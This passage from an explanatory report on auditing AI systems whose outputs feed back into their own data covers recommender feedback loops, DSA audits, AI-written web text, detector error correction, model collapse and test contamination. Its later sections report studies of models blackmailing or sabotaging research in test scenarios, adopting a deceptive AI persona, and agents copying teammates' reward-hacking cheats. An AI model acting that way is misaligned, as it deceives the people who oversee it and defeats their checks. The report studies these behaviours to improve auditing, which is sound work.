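- The company can divide the content as well as the users. Each algorithm then has fewer items to recommend.
- Each algorithm can give less weight to data that it would have been unlikely to collect itself, as *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes. This requires a good estimate of which algorithm would have produced each record.

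These designs should all preserve the feedback between an algorithm and its own users. Brennan and colleagues argue that a test should measure that feedback because it will continue after the company adopts the algorithm.

The X experiment had too few participants to change the platform's training data noticeably. The philosopher Belén Laspra, one of Science Media Centre Spain's experts, puts the number of American adults who use X at about 54 million. Because so few people took part, participants with a chronological feed still read posts by people who used the algorithmic feed and may have learned to write what it promotes. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of changing one person's feed while almost everyone else's stays the same. Removing the algorithm for all users could have a larger or smaller effect, and might also change what people post.

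### Simulating the long run

Experiments rarely last long enough to show whether years of recommendations narrow people's tastes, so researchers often simulate users instead. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) built a simulation from Amazon customers' purchases. Each simulated customer picks a recommended item with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently. The team concluded that the feedback loop made each customer's purchases more diverse but concentrated total demand on a few popular items.

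Four months later, largely the same team reached a different conclusion about individuals. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) added music-listening data and ran the simulation for 24 months, with regular retraining. At the end, simulated music listeners with a higher adoption rate had more diverse habits, as before. But individual diversity fell over time at every adoption rate, so the researchers called the apparent increase illusory.

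Comparing adoption rates on the same date estimates the effect of following recommendations, while comparing the first month with the last also includes everything else that changes. The simulations included an adoption rate of zero. If diversity falls even when nobody follows recommendations, they cannot be the only cause. Another cause may be the model's assumptions about how users choose for themselves. When they do, 40% of their options are generally popular items, 40% are items they have often chosen before, and only 20% are new to them. A model in which people grew bored with old favourites might show diversity rising instead.

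The measure of diversity also affects the conclusion. Barlacchi and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a person consumes every item in their history equally often and approaches 1 when a single item dominates. Someone who plays two artists ten times each scores 0, the most diverse result possible, while someone who plays one artist 50 times and nine others once each scores 0.75, despite hearing five times as many artists. For one recommender, the researchers found that diversity on this measure rose because listeners divided their attention more evenly among familiar music, without exploring more.

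The effect on the concentration of total demand also varied. With one algorithm on the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient for all purchases rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did, but changes in the music data were small. An auditor can use such simulations to decide what to measure on a real platform, but not to estimate how much a particular platform has narrowed its users' tastes.

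Simulation can also help to detect changes in preferences that engagement figures miss. As Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out, a system that completely replaced a user's preferences would still score well if the user stayed engaged. They propose training a model on past interactions to predict how people's preferences would change under a new recommender. The auditor then compares this with a baseline, such as the "natural" change that would occur if recommendations were random. The distance between the two is

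D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · vₜ],

where xₜ is the item the user chooses at time t, uₜ the preferences the user has developed under the recommender, and vₜ the preferences the user would have had under the baseline. Each product is the value of the item to someone with those preferences. If a video is worth 0.8 to the user now but would have been worth 0.3 under the baseline, it adds 0.5 to the distance.

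In a simulated test, the learned model predicted preference changes almost as well as a model that knew the exact rules governing the users. But the researchers generated the users' behaviour from an existing theory, and the method assumes that the auditor knows how preferences lead to choices. A large distance does not prove harm, because a recommender that introduced someone to chamber music could produce the same distance as one that drew them into gambling. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat a large distance as a reason to investigate further.

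### What the first Digital Services Act audits tested

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reviews four reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The paper examines how the auditors checked compliance with rules on control over recommendations, advertising to minors and the use of sensitive data in advertising.

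For the rule that users must be able to change how a platform recommends content, the auditors ran different tests:

| Platform | What the auditors reported |
|---|---|
| YouTube | They compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and found that the settings had an influence, but did not report how much. |
| Facebook and Instagram | They checked that users could find the options easily and select them at any time. |
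| TikTok | They could not establish that the options had worked throughout the period, because they lacked evidence about all the changes to the system. |

Checks on the other rules also relied heavily on settings and declarations. YouTube's auditors reported that the platform could distinguish minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no error rate. Meta's auditors relied on users' stated ages. To check that advertisers did not use sensitive data to target people, TikTok's auditors tested whether the platform blocked forbidden keywords. That test would not detect an advertiser who reached the same people through their viewing habits.

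Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted they lacked evidence, while other platforms received positive ones despite similar gaps. A reader who compared only the conclusions might therefore mistake a more candid audit for a worse platform. The review used only the public versions of the reports, so the auditors may have done more detailed work than it could assess. It also did not cover the sections on wider risks to society, where evidence about political effects would be more relevant.

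The researchers recommend that auditors simulate users and observe how the platform responds. For example, to test an option meant to turn off personal profiling, an auditor could build two accounts with very different viewing histories and select it on both. If the two accounts' recommendations still differed by more than those of two accounts with identical histories, the platform would probably still be using the histories. The auditor would need to repeat the test throughout the year, because the platform may retrain or replace the system a week after any test.

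## Web text: measuring language models against a corpus they help to write

A recommender system mostly changes its own users' data, but a language model can also change the data that developers of other models collect, because people publish its output on web pages.

Linguists use web text as a sample of human language, for instance to track how often people use a word. Developers use it to train models and to score them, by holding back some text and measuring how well a model predicts it. AI-written pages interfere with all three uses. A word may become more common online because people's vocabulary has changed or because models wrote more of the pages. A new model may learn patterns from older models' output. And a model may get a better score only because similar models wrote part of the test.

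### Why newer text can be easier to predict

The usual score is perplexity, and lower is better. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token (a word or part of one) before seeing it, then averages the results. This average is called the loss or log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20.

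The score may soon matter for safety policy. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that AI developers should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. In a reply from Anthropic, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes the proposal as a series of common limits that labs would not cross until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. If AI-written test text lowers a model's perplexity, a lab could seem to have reached a limit before it had.

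AI-written text is easier for language models to predict than human text. *Decoupling Content and Expression* (2025) attributes this to training, which encourages models to produce common patterns. In tests reported in *Detecting the Machine* (2026), AI text had 0.24 to 0.45 times the perplexity of human text.

Suppose two models have the perplexities below, and 24% of the tokens in a new test come from AI text. Each model's perplexity on the mixture is e raised to the weighted average of its two log-perplexities.

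| Test text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 20 | 19 |
| AI text only | 7 | 9 |
| 76% human, 24% AI | 15.5 | 15.9 |

Model A's perplexity falls by 22% when the tester switches from human text to the mixture, although the model has not changed. Model B predicts human text better than model A but predicts the mixture worse. This could happen if model A's predecessors wrote many of the AI pages. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) measured how well models predict their own output. That output was often the easiest for them to predict, followed by human text they had modified, and then unmodified human text.

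The figures in *Detecting the Machine* come from small, older models such as GPT-2, so the gap may differ for current models. An auditor can measure it by scoring the model separately on texts known to be written by humans and texts known to be written by AI.

### How much web text do models write?

Nobody can check the authorship of millions of pages by hand, so researchers use detectors, programs that estimate from a text's wording whether a model wrote it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web between January 2019 and August 2026. The snapshots come from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that many developers use to train language models. The researchers estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a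 year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. It flagged 10% of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it flagged 35%.

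The 10% figure is lower than the 35% figure because the web still contains many pages from before ChatGPT existed. The 35% figure is closer to the share of new writing that involves AI, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these may not be typical. The difference between 10% and 24% is harder to explain, partly because only Visokay and colleagues corrected for their detectors' mistakes.

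### Correcting for a detector's errors

A detector misses some AI pages, so its sensitivity is below 100%, and flags some human ones, so its specificity is too. If t is the true share of AI pages, then

flagged share = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for t gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

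Suppose a detector with 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 12% of pages. The true share of AI-written pages is (0.12 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.98 − 1), or 17%. In a sample of 1,000 pages, about 172 would be AI-written. The detector would flag 103 of these and 17 of the 828 human-written pages, for a total of 120.

If specificity is only 95% because people now write more like models, the same 12% implies a true share of 13%. The detector's errors can therefore matter more than sampling error, which is tiny in a study of millions of pages.

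Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, which estimates the error rates and the share of AI pages together. To measure specificity, they ran the detectors on pages that Common Crawl captured before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models. They had set their main detector, Open Pangram, to flag 1% of the human texts in a standard test set. It flagged 4.5% of the old web pages in English only and 28.5% of those in English and another language. The false alarms clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates triggered many of them. A correction based on the test set would have counted these false alarms as AI text.

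The researchers also ran a commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged only two, neither of which Open Pangram had flagged. This is good evidence that Open Pangram's flags on old pages were errors rather than detections of early AI text.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires texts known to come from a model. Open Pangram's sensitivity on English text ranged from 66% to 100% across test sets. Visokay and colleagues left out results on texts like those used to train the detector. Including them would have raised the average sensitivity for fully AI-generated English text from about 73% to 90% and lowered the estimated share of AI pages by roughly a fifth.

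For other languages, the measured sensitivity was only 36%. That figure came from a single test set of text written by models from around 2023, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the test sets covered. The study estimates that 17% of non-English pages contain AI text. If the detector's true sensitivity on these pages were 50%, the simple formula would give about 12%.

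A second detector, Binoculars, also scored the English and bilingual pages, but according to the fitted model it did little better than chance on them, so the estimate depends mainly on Open Pangram. The 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% is narrow because the sample is huge and the model relies on strong assumptions about the detectors, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

### Why the two estimates differ

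Visokay and colleagues included every language, while Bestvater and colleagues looked only at English. This difference makes the gap between their estimates harder to explain, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English-only pages (32.8%) than on the web as a whole. Bestvater and colleagues' estimate for English was 10%.

Page length could account for part of the difference. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, because detectors are unreliable on short passages. About 58% of the captured pages qualified, and among those, long pages were about twice as likely as short ones to contain AI text. If the same 58% applied to English pages and the excluded pages contained no AI text, the share among all English pages would be 0.58 × 32.8%, or 19%.

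Both studies used Open Pangram, which scores each text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), but they also used different cutoffs. Pew Research Center flagged pages that scored 0.2 or more, including about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues found a rate of 4.5%, which suggests a looser cutoff, although they also sampled more heavily from prominent websites, where false alarms were more common. A stricter cutoff causes fewer false alarms but misses more AI text.

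The remaining difference comes from correcting for detector errors. If a detector with 99% specificity and 72% sensitivity flags 10% of pages, the true share is about 13%. For the true share to be 19%, sensitivity would have to be only 48%. Sensitivity that low is possible with a strict cutoff and, together with page length, would reconcile the two studies. Researchers could check the sensitivity by applying the 0.2 cutoff to texts known to come from current models.

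The studies agree better on where AI text is common than on how much there is:

| Type of website | Flagged by Bestvater and colleagues, early 2026 | Estimated by Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

In both studies, AI text is about twice as common on .com sites as on .org sites, and rarest on educational and government sites.

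### When people begin to write like models

Auditors can use web pages from before 2022 to measure a detector's current specificity only if people still write as they did then. Suppose 12.7% of pages contain AI text in two successive years, and the detector's sensitivity stays at 60%. If its specificity falls from 98% to 95% because human writing has changed, the share of pages it flags rises from 9.4% to 12%. An auditor who still assumes 98% would wrongly report that AI text had grown from 12.7% to 17.2% of pages.

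There is some evidence that human writing has shifted toward words that language models overuse. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave a language model the first halves of news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its continuations with the original endings. In English, the verb "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of 100,000 model continuations and 16 of the human ones. Juzek then counted the 20 words the model overused most in each language in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their use rose by an average of 15.1%, while the use of comparison words fell by 4.5%. The overused words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages and less common in the other eight.

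Some of the later articles may contain AI text, so this does not establish that journalists changed their vocabulary. If models use these words ten times as often as people do, the whole 15% rise could occur with AI text making up only 1.7% of the news. For several English words the ratio is far higher than ten, so even less AI text would be enough.

Speech is better evidence than writing of changes in people's own word choice, since people rarely read out a chatbot's words in unscripted conversation. Juzek cites studies that found a shift towards AI-preferred words in unscripted speech too. But a shift in a few words may not affect a detector that relies on many other features of a text.

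Scientific writing has also changed in some respects. In *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026) studied millions of abstracts from an archive of research papers. An index based on dashes and the words "significant", "crucial" and "showcase" rose sharply from 2023. The general distribution of common and rare words changed little, and vocabulary grew slightly faster than before, but the list of the most common words changed more quickly. These abstracts mix human and AI writing, so they cannot show how scientists now write without help. A surge of papers about language models could also have brought new words into the list.

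Visokay and colleagues allowed for such changes by letting each detector's error rates shift once after 2021. For English-only pages, a typical shift under their assumptions would move the false-alarm rate from 4.5% to about 3% or 7%. The effect on the result depends on how common AI text is. With a sensitivity of 72.5%, the simple formula shows what happens if false alarms increase by this typical amount:

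| Pages | AI share if human writing has not changed | AI share if false alarms increased |
|---|---|---|
| English-only | 33% | 30% |
| .gov | 6% | 3% |

Pre-2022 text is therefore enough to establish that AI text has become common on English pages, but it is a weak basis for claims about government sites or small year-to-year changes. A single shift also cannot represent people gradually writing more like models. If a detector finds less AI text than before, an auditor cannot tell from the web pages alone whether the amount has fallen or the detector has become worse at recognising it.

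The same problem affects judgements about individual pages. If a detector has 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity, 86% of the pages it flags contain AI text when the true share of such pages is 17%, but only 66% do when the true share is 6%. A flag is weak evidence against a particular author, especially on a site where few people use AI.

### What model collapse means

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can occur when each generation of models trains on text from the one before. Part of the cause is sampling error. Suppose a word makes up one in 100,000 words of human writing, and a model learns word frequencies from a sample of 100,000 words. There is a 37% chance that the sample does not contain the word. If the model then never produces the word, a successor trained only on its output cannot learn it. If every generation trains on 100,000 words from the previous one,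 the chance that the word has vanished is 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. Common words survive much longer, so rare words, facts and styles disappear first. Models also introduce errors, for example by favouring typical phrases, and their successors can inherit these and add more.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned successive generations of a small language model, each on text generated by the previous one, and performance got worse over the generations. When they kept 10% of the original human data in each round, the damage was much smaller. Their main experiment assumes that developers discard all human text, which real developers have no reason to do.

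Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that models can avoid collapse if new AI text adds to the human text instead of replacing it. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each model estimates an average from n data points, and the first model, trained on human data, has an expected squared error of 1 unit. Each model then generates n new points around its estimate.

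| Data for the tenth model | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Only the ninth model's output | 10 |
| The human data and all earlier models' output | 1.55 |
| The same total amount of data, all from people | 0.1 |

The error grows by one unit per generation if each generation replaces the data. If the data accumulate instead, the kth generation adds only 1/k² units, so the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The accumulated human data thus prevent collapse. But the tenth model is still less accurate than the first, even though it has ten times as much data. If all that data were human, its error would be a tenth of the first model's.

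The result also assumes that each model's errors are random. If AI text is wrong in a consistent direction, more data may not help. When 10% of the data overstate a quantity by 5 units, the average stays 0.5 units too high however large the dataset becomes. In a related result for regression models, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop performance from improving as the dataset grows. This collapse is weaker than the one in the 2024 experiment, because the model stops improving but does not get steadily worse.

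So far the leading models show no visible decline. OpenAI's published results, which Raschka describes as measurements on held-out code, show base models improving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Kaplan reports falling loss for Anthropic's models too. These results count against a general collapse, but a model's average performance can improve while its performance on rare material gets worse. If the test includes recent AI-written code or text, some of the improvement may come from easier material. An auditor who wants to detect collapse early should test rare words, minority dialects and little-known facts separately.

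The share of AI text on the web is also a poor guide to its share in training data, because developers select pages and give some more weight than others. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the most heavily linked websites and 27.5% of those from the least linked. A developer who favours heavily linked sites may therefore take in much less AI text than one who uses every page. An auditor needs to know the composition of the training data after filtering to judge the risk.

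### Keeping text that models did not write

The easiest protection against model-written text is a dated archive. If Common Crawl captured a page in 2019, no later model can have written the captured text. The auditor should rely on the capture date, since a website's owner can revise a page without changing its displayed publication date. Small amounts of text from earlier models such as GPT-2 may remain. A more serious limitation is that old text lacks recent events and expressions, and developers have probably trained on much of it, so a good score may partly reflect memorization.

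Filtering newer text with a detector is not enough. In the earlier example of 1,000 pages, removing the flagged pages leaves 880, of which 69 still contain AI text, reducing the AI share from 17% to 8%. It also removes 17 human pages, which are unlikely to be a random selection. A detector based on perplexity will tend to discard the human writing that models predict most easily, which makes the remaining test harder than ordinary human text.

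Auditors need not guess how a document was written if its publisher or data supplier records who wrote it, when, which AI tools they used, and how much of the final text came from a model. A yes-or-no label would not distinguish a corrected spelling from a generated page. AITDNA, one of the collections that Visokay and colleagues used, shows that finer records are possible, because it records the share of tokens that the model produced. Recruited authors wrote its 353 English texts, 95 without AI and 258 together with a model. Open Pangram flagged 94% of the jointly written texts and Binoculars only 34%, a difference that a collection of purely human and purely AI texts would not have revealed.

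Auditors also need newly commissioned human text to check whether detectors still work. They could pay people to write under supervision, without AI, and repeat this every year with the same instructions. A rise in the share of these texts that a detector flags would show that its specificity had fallen. If a detector flags 5% of human texts, auditors would need about 1,800 texts to measure that rate to within one percentage point, while 95 texts would measure it only to within about four. The writers should produce the kinds of page that the audit covers, such as product descriptions or local news, because a detector's error rate on essays may not apply to them. Auditors should also generate new text with current models each year to recheck the detector's sensitivity.

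The commissioned text can also be used to test language models, provided developers do not see it in advance. Suppose a new model improves on its predecessor's perplexity by 17% on recent web pages (from 18 to 15), but by only 1% on newly commissioned human text (from 20 to 19.8). Before treating the 17% as progress, the auditor should find out how many of those web pages came from models like the one being tested.

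## Safety tests when published text and other agents change a model's behaviour

Developers train new language models on web text that includes stories about AI, research on AI misbehaviour and the contents of published tests. This text can change how a model behaves as well as how well it predicts words. Developers test a model's safety by putting it in situations where it could deceive someone, seek power or break a rule, and counting how often it does. Researchers call such behaviour misaligned if it goes against what the model's developers or users intended.

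A safety test score describes one version of a model in one setting. For example, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research in a test scenario if the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment as severe as it later found.

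### Training on stories about AI

A model trained on text that often describes AI systems deceiving their makers may learn to deceive its own. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, the researchers added AI-generated articles and stories, about 1% of the training text, with AI systems behaving badly in one model's text and well in the other's.

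Each model then answered 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
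| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The stories of aligned AI had by far the largest effect. The researchers had generated about 2,800 of them for each matching question, so the fall to 9% could partly reflect training on material written to match the test. The fall to 6% on the other questions shows that the model learned more than the answers to particular questions, although both sets had the same format and covered similar topics. The stories of misaligned AI made no difference on the other questions. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs.

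All four models then received the same further training, which included safety examples. On the first set of questions, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained on stories of aligned AI chose it 9% of the time. But the model trained on stories of misaligned AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so an auditor would have ranked those two models in opposite orders before and after the further training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

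### What follows for frontier models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model much more capable than the models Tice and colleagues used. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents, another on 230,000 of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

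On the original questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In tests based on conversations, both kinds of document generally led to similar scores, at least as good as the third copy's. On one of these tests, the misaligned documents produced better behaviour than the aligned ones. In tests where the model acted as an agent and used tools to carry out tasks, the average scores did not differ significantly.

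Kutasov and colleagues had more success when they trained a Claude model on descriptions of the principles Anthropic wants it to follow and on stories of AI behaving well. This reduced its rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses.

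Text about AI can therefore affect the safety scores of deployed models. But a frontier model may not show the same fall from 45% to 9%, because the effect depends on the documents, the later training and how closely the test resembles either. These experiments also don't establish where existing misbehaviour came from. Euronews (2026) quotes Anthropic as believing that Claude's blackmail originated in internet text that portrays AI as evil. That is plausible, but stories that portray AI as good might reduce blackmail whatever its cause.

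An auditor also cannot rely on a model's stated beliefs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used synthetic documents to teach a model that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) was compatible with being aligned. Its answers expressed this belief even under adversarial questioning, but misalignment still spread to other behaviour when the model learned to reward hack.

### When a published test enters the training data

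Publishing a safety test can change the next model that takes it. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, quoted by Willison, an early version of the model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research. The early version had probably trained on transcripts that the researchers had published. Anthropic largely removed the behaviour with further training. It also began adding canary strings to the transcripts it publishes. These unique codes help developers find the transcripts and exclude them from training data.

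In that case, the published material made a later model behave worse. Training on material that resembles a test can also make a model look safer than it is. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios similar to their tests, with responses that explained the ethical reasons for behaving well. Misaligned behaviour in the tests fell from 22% to about 3%, but they report that this kind of training did not reduce misalignment on separate measures. Training on conversations in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas produced a similar fall with far less data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment.

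Ability tests have the same problem, known as contamination. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), questions and answers can enter training data through copied test files, blog posts, teaching materials and collections of practice questions. Some developers also add them deliberately. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), adding six tests to a model's training data raised its average score on them from 42% to 53%.

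*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for contamination by letting models continue writing after they had answered a test question. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced other questions and answers from the same test that were not in its input. Across many runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers counted every reproduced item as wrong, the model's average score over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among four models.

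This correction is probably too large, because the model might have solved some of those problems anyway. Its published GSM8K scores imply that it answered about 92% of the reproduced problems correctly and 86% of the others. A correction based on this six-point gap could be too small, since the model may also have trained on problems it did not reproduce.

Contamination can raise models' scores without changing their ranking. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 older public models on original and reworded questions and found almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.997. If a test appears to a similar extent in every model's training data, their scores rise together. But if a regulator requires a minimum score, every model could pass because of contamination.

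### Private, dated and refreshed tests

A private test limits contamination because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, has one public set of questions, a private set for scoring models, and 672 more in reserve in case the private set leaks. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably trained on the public set.

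Comparing scores on public and private questions requires enough questions of similar difficulty. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 private ones. Models answered 68% of the public questions and 72% of the private ones correctly, but its developers note that this does not rule out contamination. If a single model scored about 70%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 percentage points, so contamination that raised its public score by 11 points could easily go unnoticed.

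Keeping test questions private doesn't prevent every kind of contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that it can occur during the test. For example, an agent with internet access might find a published solution.

A dated test uses only questions written after the developer collected the model's training data. Kutasov and colleagues instead chose models to suit an existing test, using ones whose main training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Auditors can also compare a model's scores on questions written before and after its training data was collected, but the newer questions may be harder. Comparing older models with newer ones is no better, as Xiao and Cheng explain, because newer models are usually more capable as well as more likely to have seen the test.

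Developers refresh a test by replacing or modifying its questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that changing 89 programming tasks lowered one agent's success rate from 76% to 63% and another's from 84% to 68%. Some of that fall may be because the new tasks were harder. Xiao and Cheng found that rewording one test lowered the scores of uncontaminated models by about 21 points. They therefore subtracted the fall in an uncontaminated model's score from the fall in the score of the model under examination.

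### Cheating that spreads between agents

Even a private, newly written test can mislead if it examines an agent alone and the agent will work with others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one of the automated checks expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. An agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty check. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that check, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

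When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether the automated checks had accepted each submission. Of the agents that saw that the checks had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of this difference could have arisen because some problems led to more cheating than others. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record, so that the agents being compared worked on the same problems. A single accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% with the model used in most experiments, from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view, which suggests a true rate below about 4% in that setting. But Vaid cites another study in which an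 earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setup.

The wording of the instructions also affected how often agents cheated. In the first round, before agents could see any teammate's work, 33% of those in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible checks. When single agents received that sentence, 44% cheated, while only 6% of agents in teams cheated without it. An auditor who compares teams with single agents therefore has to give both the same instructions.

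Testing agents one at a time can miss this problem because, even if each agent rarely cheats, at least one agent in a large team is likely to. If 16 agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. If the automated checks accept that cheat, the other agents are no longer in the situation the auditor tested.

An agent's history can also affect whether it cheats. Vaid gave some agents a second problem and showed them no teammates' work on it. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no teammates' work on either problem. Rejecting cheats offered only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

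### Randomising whole groups

A test of agents working together should treat each group as one observation, because agents in a group influence each other. The news site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind study in which fake mathematical proofs spread among 100 agents within 27 minutes, while other agents reported the cheating. This shows that cheating can spread between agents, but estimating how often it does would require testing more groups.

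*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) measured how similar agents become within a group. In groups of eight copies of the same model, up to 13% of the variation in the outcome lay between groups. At 13%, by the formula used earlier for students in the same school, 80 such agents in ten groups would provide about as much information as 42 independent ones. If the same percentage applied to groups of 256, more than 3,000 agents in 12 groups would provide only as much information as about 90 independent ones.

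An auditor can run a group-level experiment as follows:

1. Set up separate groups with the size, tools, instructions and shared memory planned for deployment.
2. Randomly assign each whole group to a condition, such as an accepted cheat or an honest solution in its record.
3. Calculate the share of agents that cheat in each group, leaving out any planted ones.
4. Compare the groups' shares, without treating the agents as independent.

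Suppose there are eight groups of 20 agents, with these results:

| Shared record | Agents that cheat in each group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted cheat | 7, 8, 11, 12 | 47.5% |
| Honest solution | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 5% |

Eight groups can be assigned to two conditions, four to each, in 70 ways, and only two of those separate the high and low results this completely. If the record had no effect, the chance of a result this extreme would be 2/70, or about 3%. With three groups in each condition, the chance could not be below 2/20, or 10%, however many agents each group contained.

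The experiment should also include agents that do the same amount of work alone. Zheng and colleagues found that 30 rounds of discussion changed agents' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire. But agents that wrote a similar amount without partners changed about three-quarters as much, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Without this comparison, an auditor might think other agents caused a change that came mostly from the length of the session.

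Group assignment works best when groups cannot influence each other. This is easier to ensure for agents than for users of a recommender system, because the auditor can give each group its own files, memory and messages.

The same design can test a safeguard. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and had honest agents in some networks post warnings about the faulty check. After three rounds, 12% of agents cheated in the networks with warnings, compared with 30% in those without. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. An audit using only that problem would have found no spread of cheating and no benefit from the warnings, so a group-level test needs varied tasks as well as enough groups.

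## Records an auditor needs and claims an audit can support

Most of the methods described so far depend on records that an organisation must start keeping before it deploys the model. An auditor who arrives a year later can still choose an estimand, but cannot recover what a nurse saw on the screen if nobody recorded it.

### The audit file

| Record | Why nobody can rebuild it later |
|---|---|
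| The population before deployment, including people turned away | Data collected after launch already reflect the model's influence |
| Every score, with its date, inputs and model version | Vendors replace models and databases overwrite old inputs, so a rerun may give different scores |
| What the user saw: a score, a label, a ranking or nothing | Staff can respond only to what appeared on the screen, and a login record does not show that |
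| The action taken, with start and end dates | Without it, a treated patient's outcome looks like an untreated patient's |
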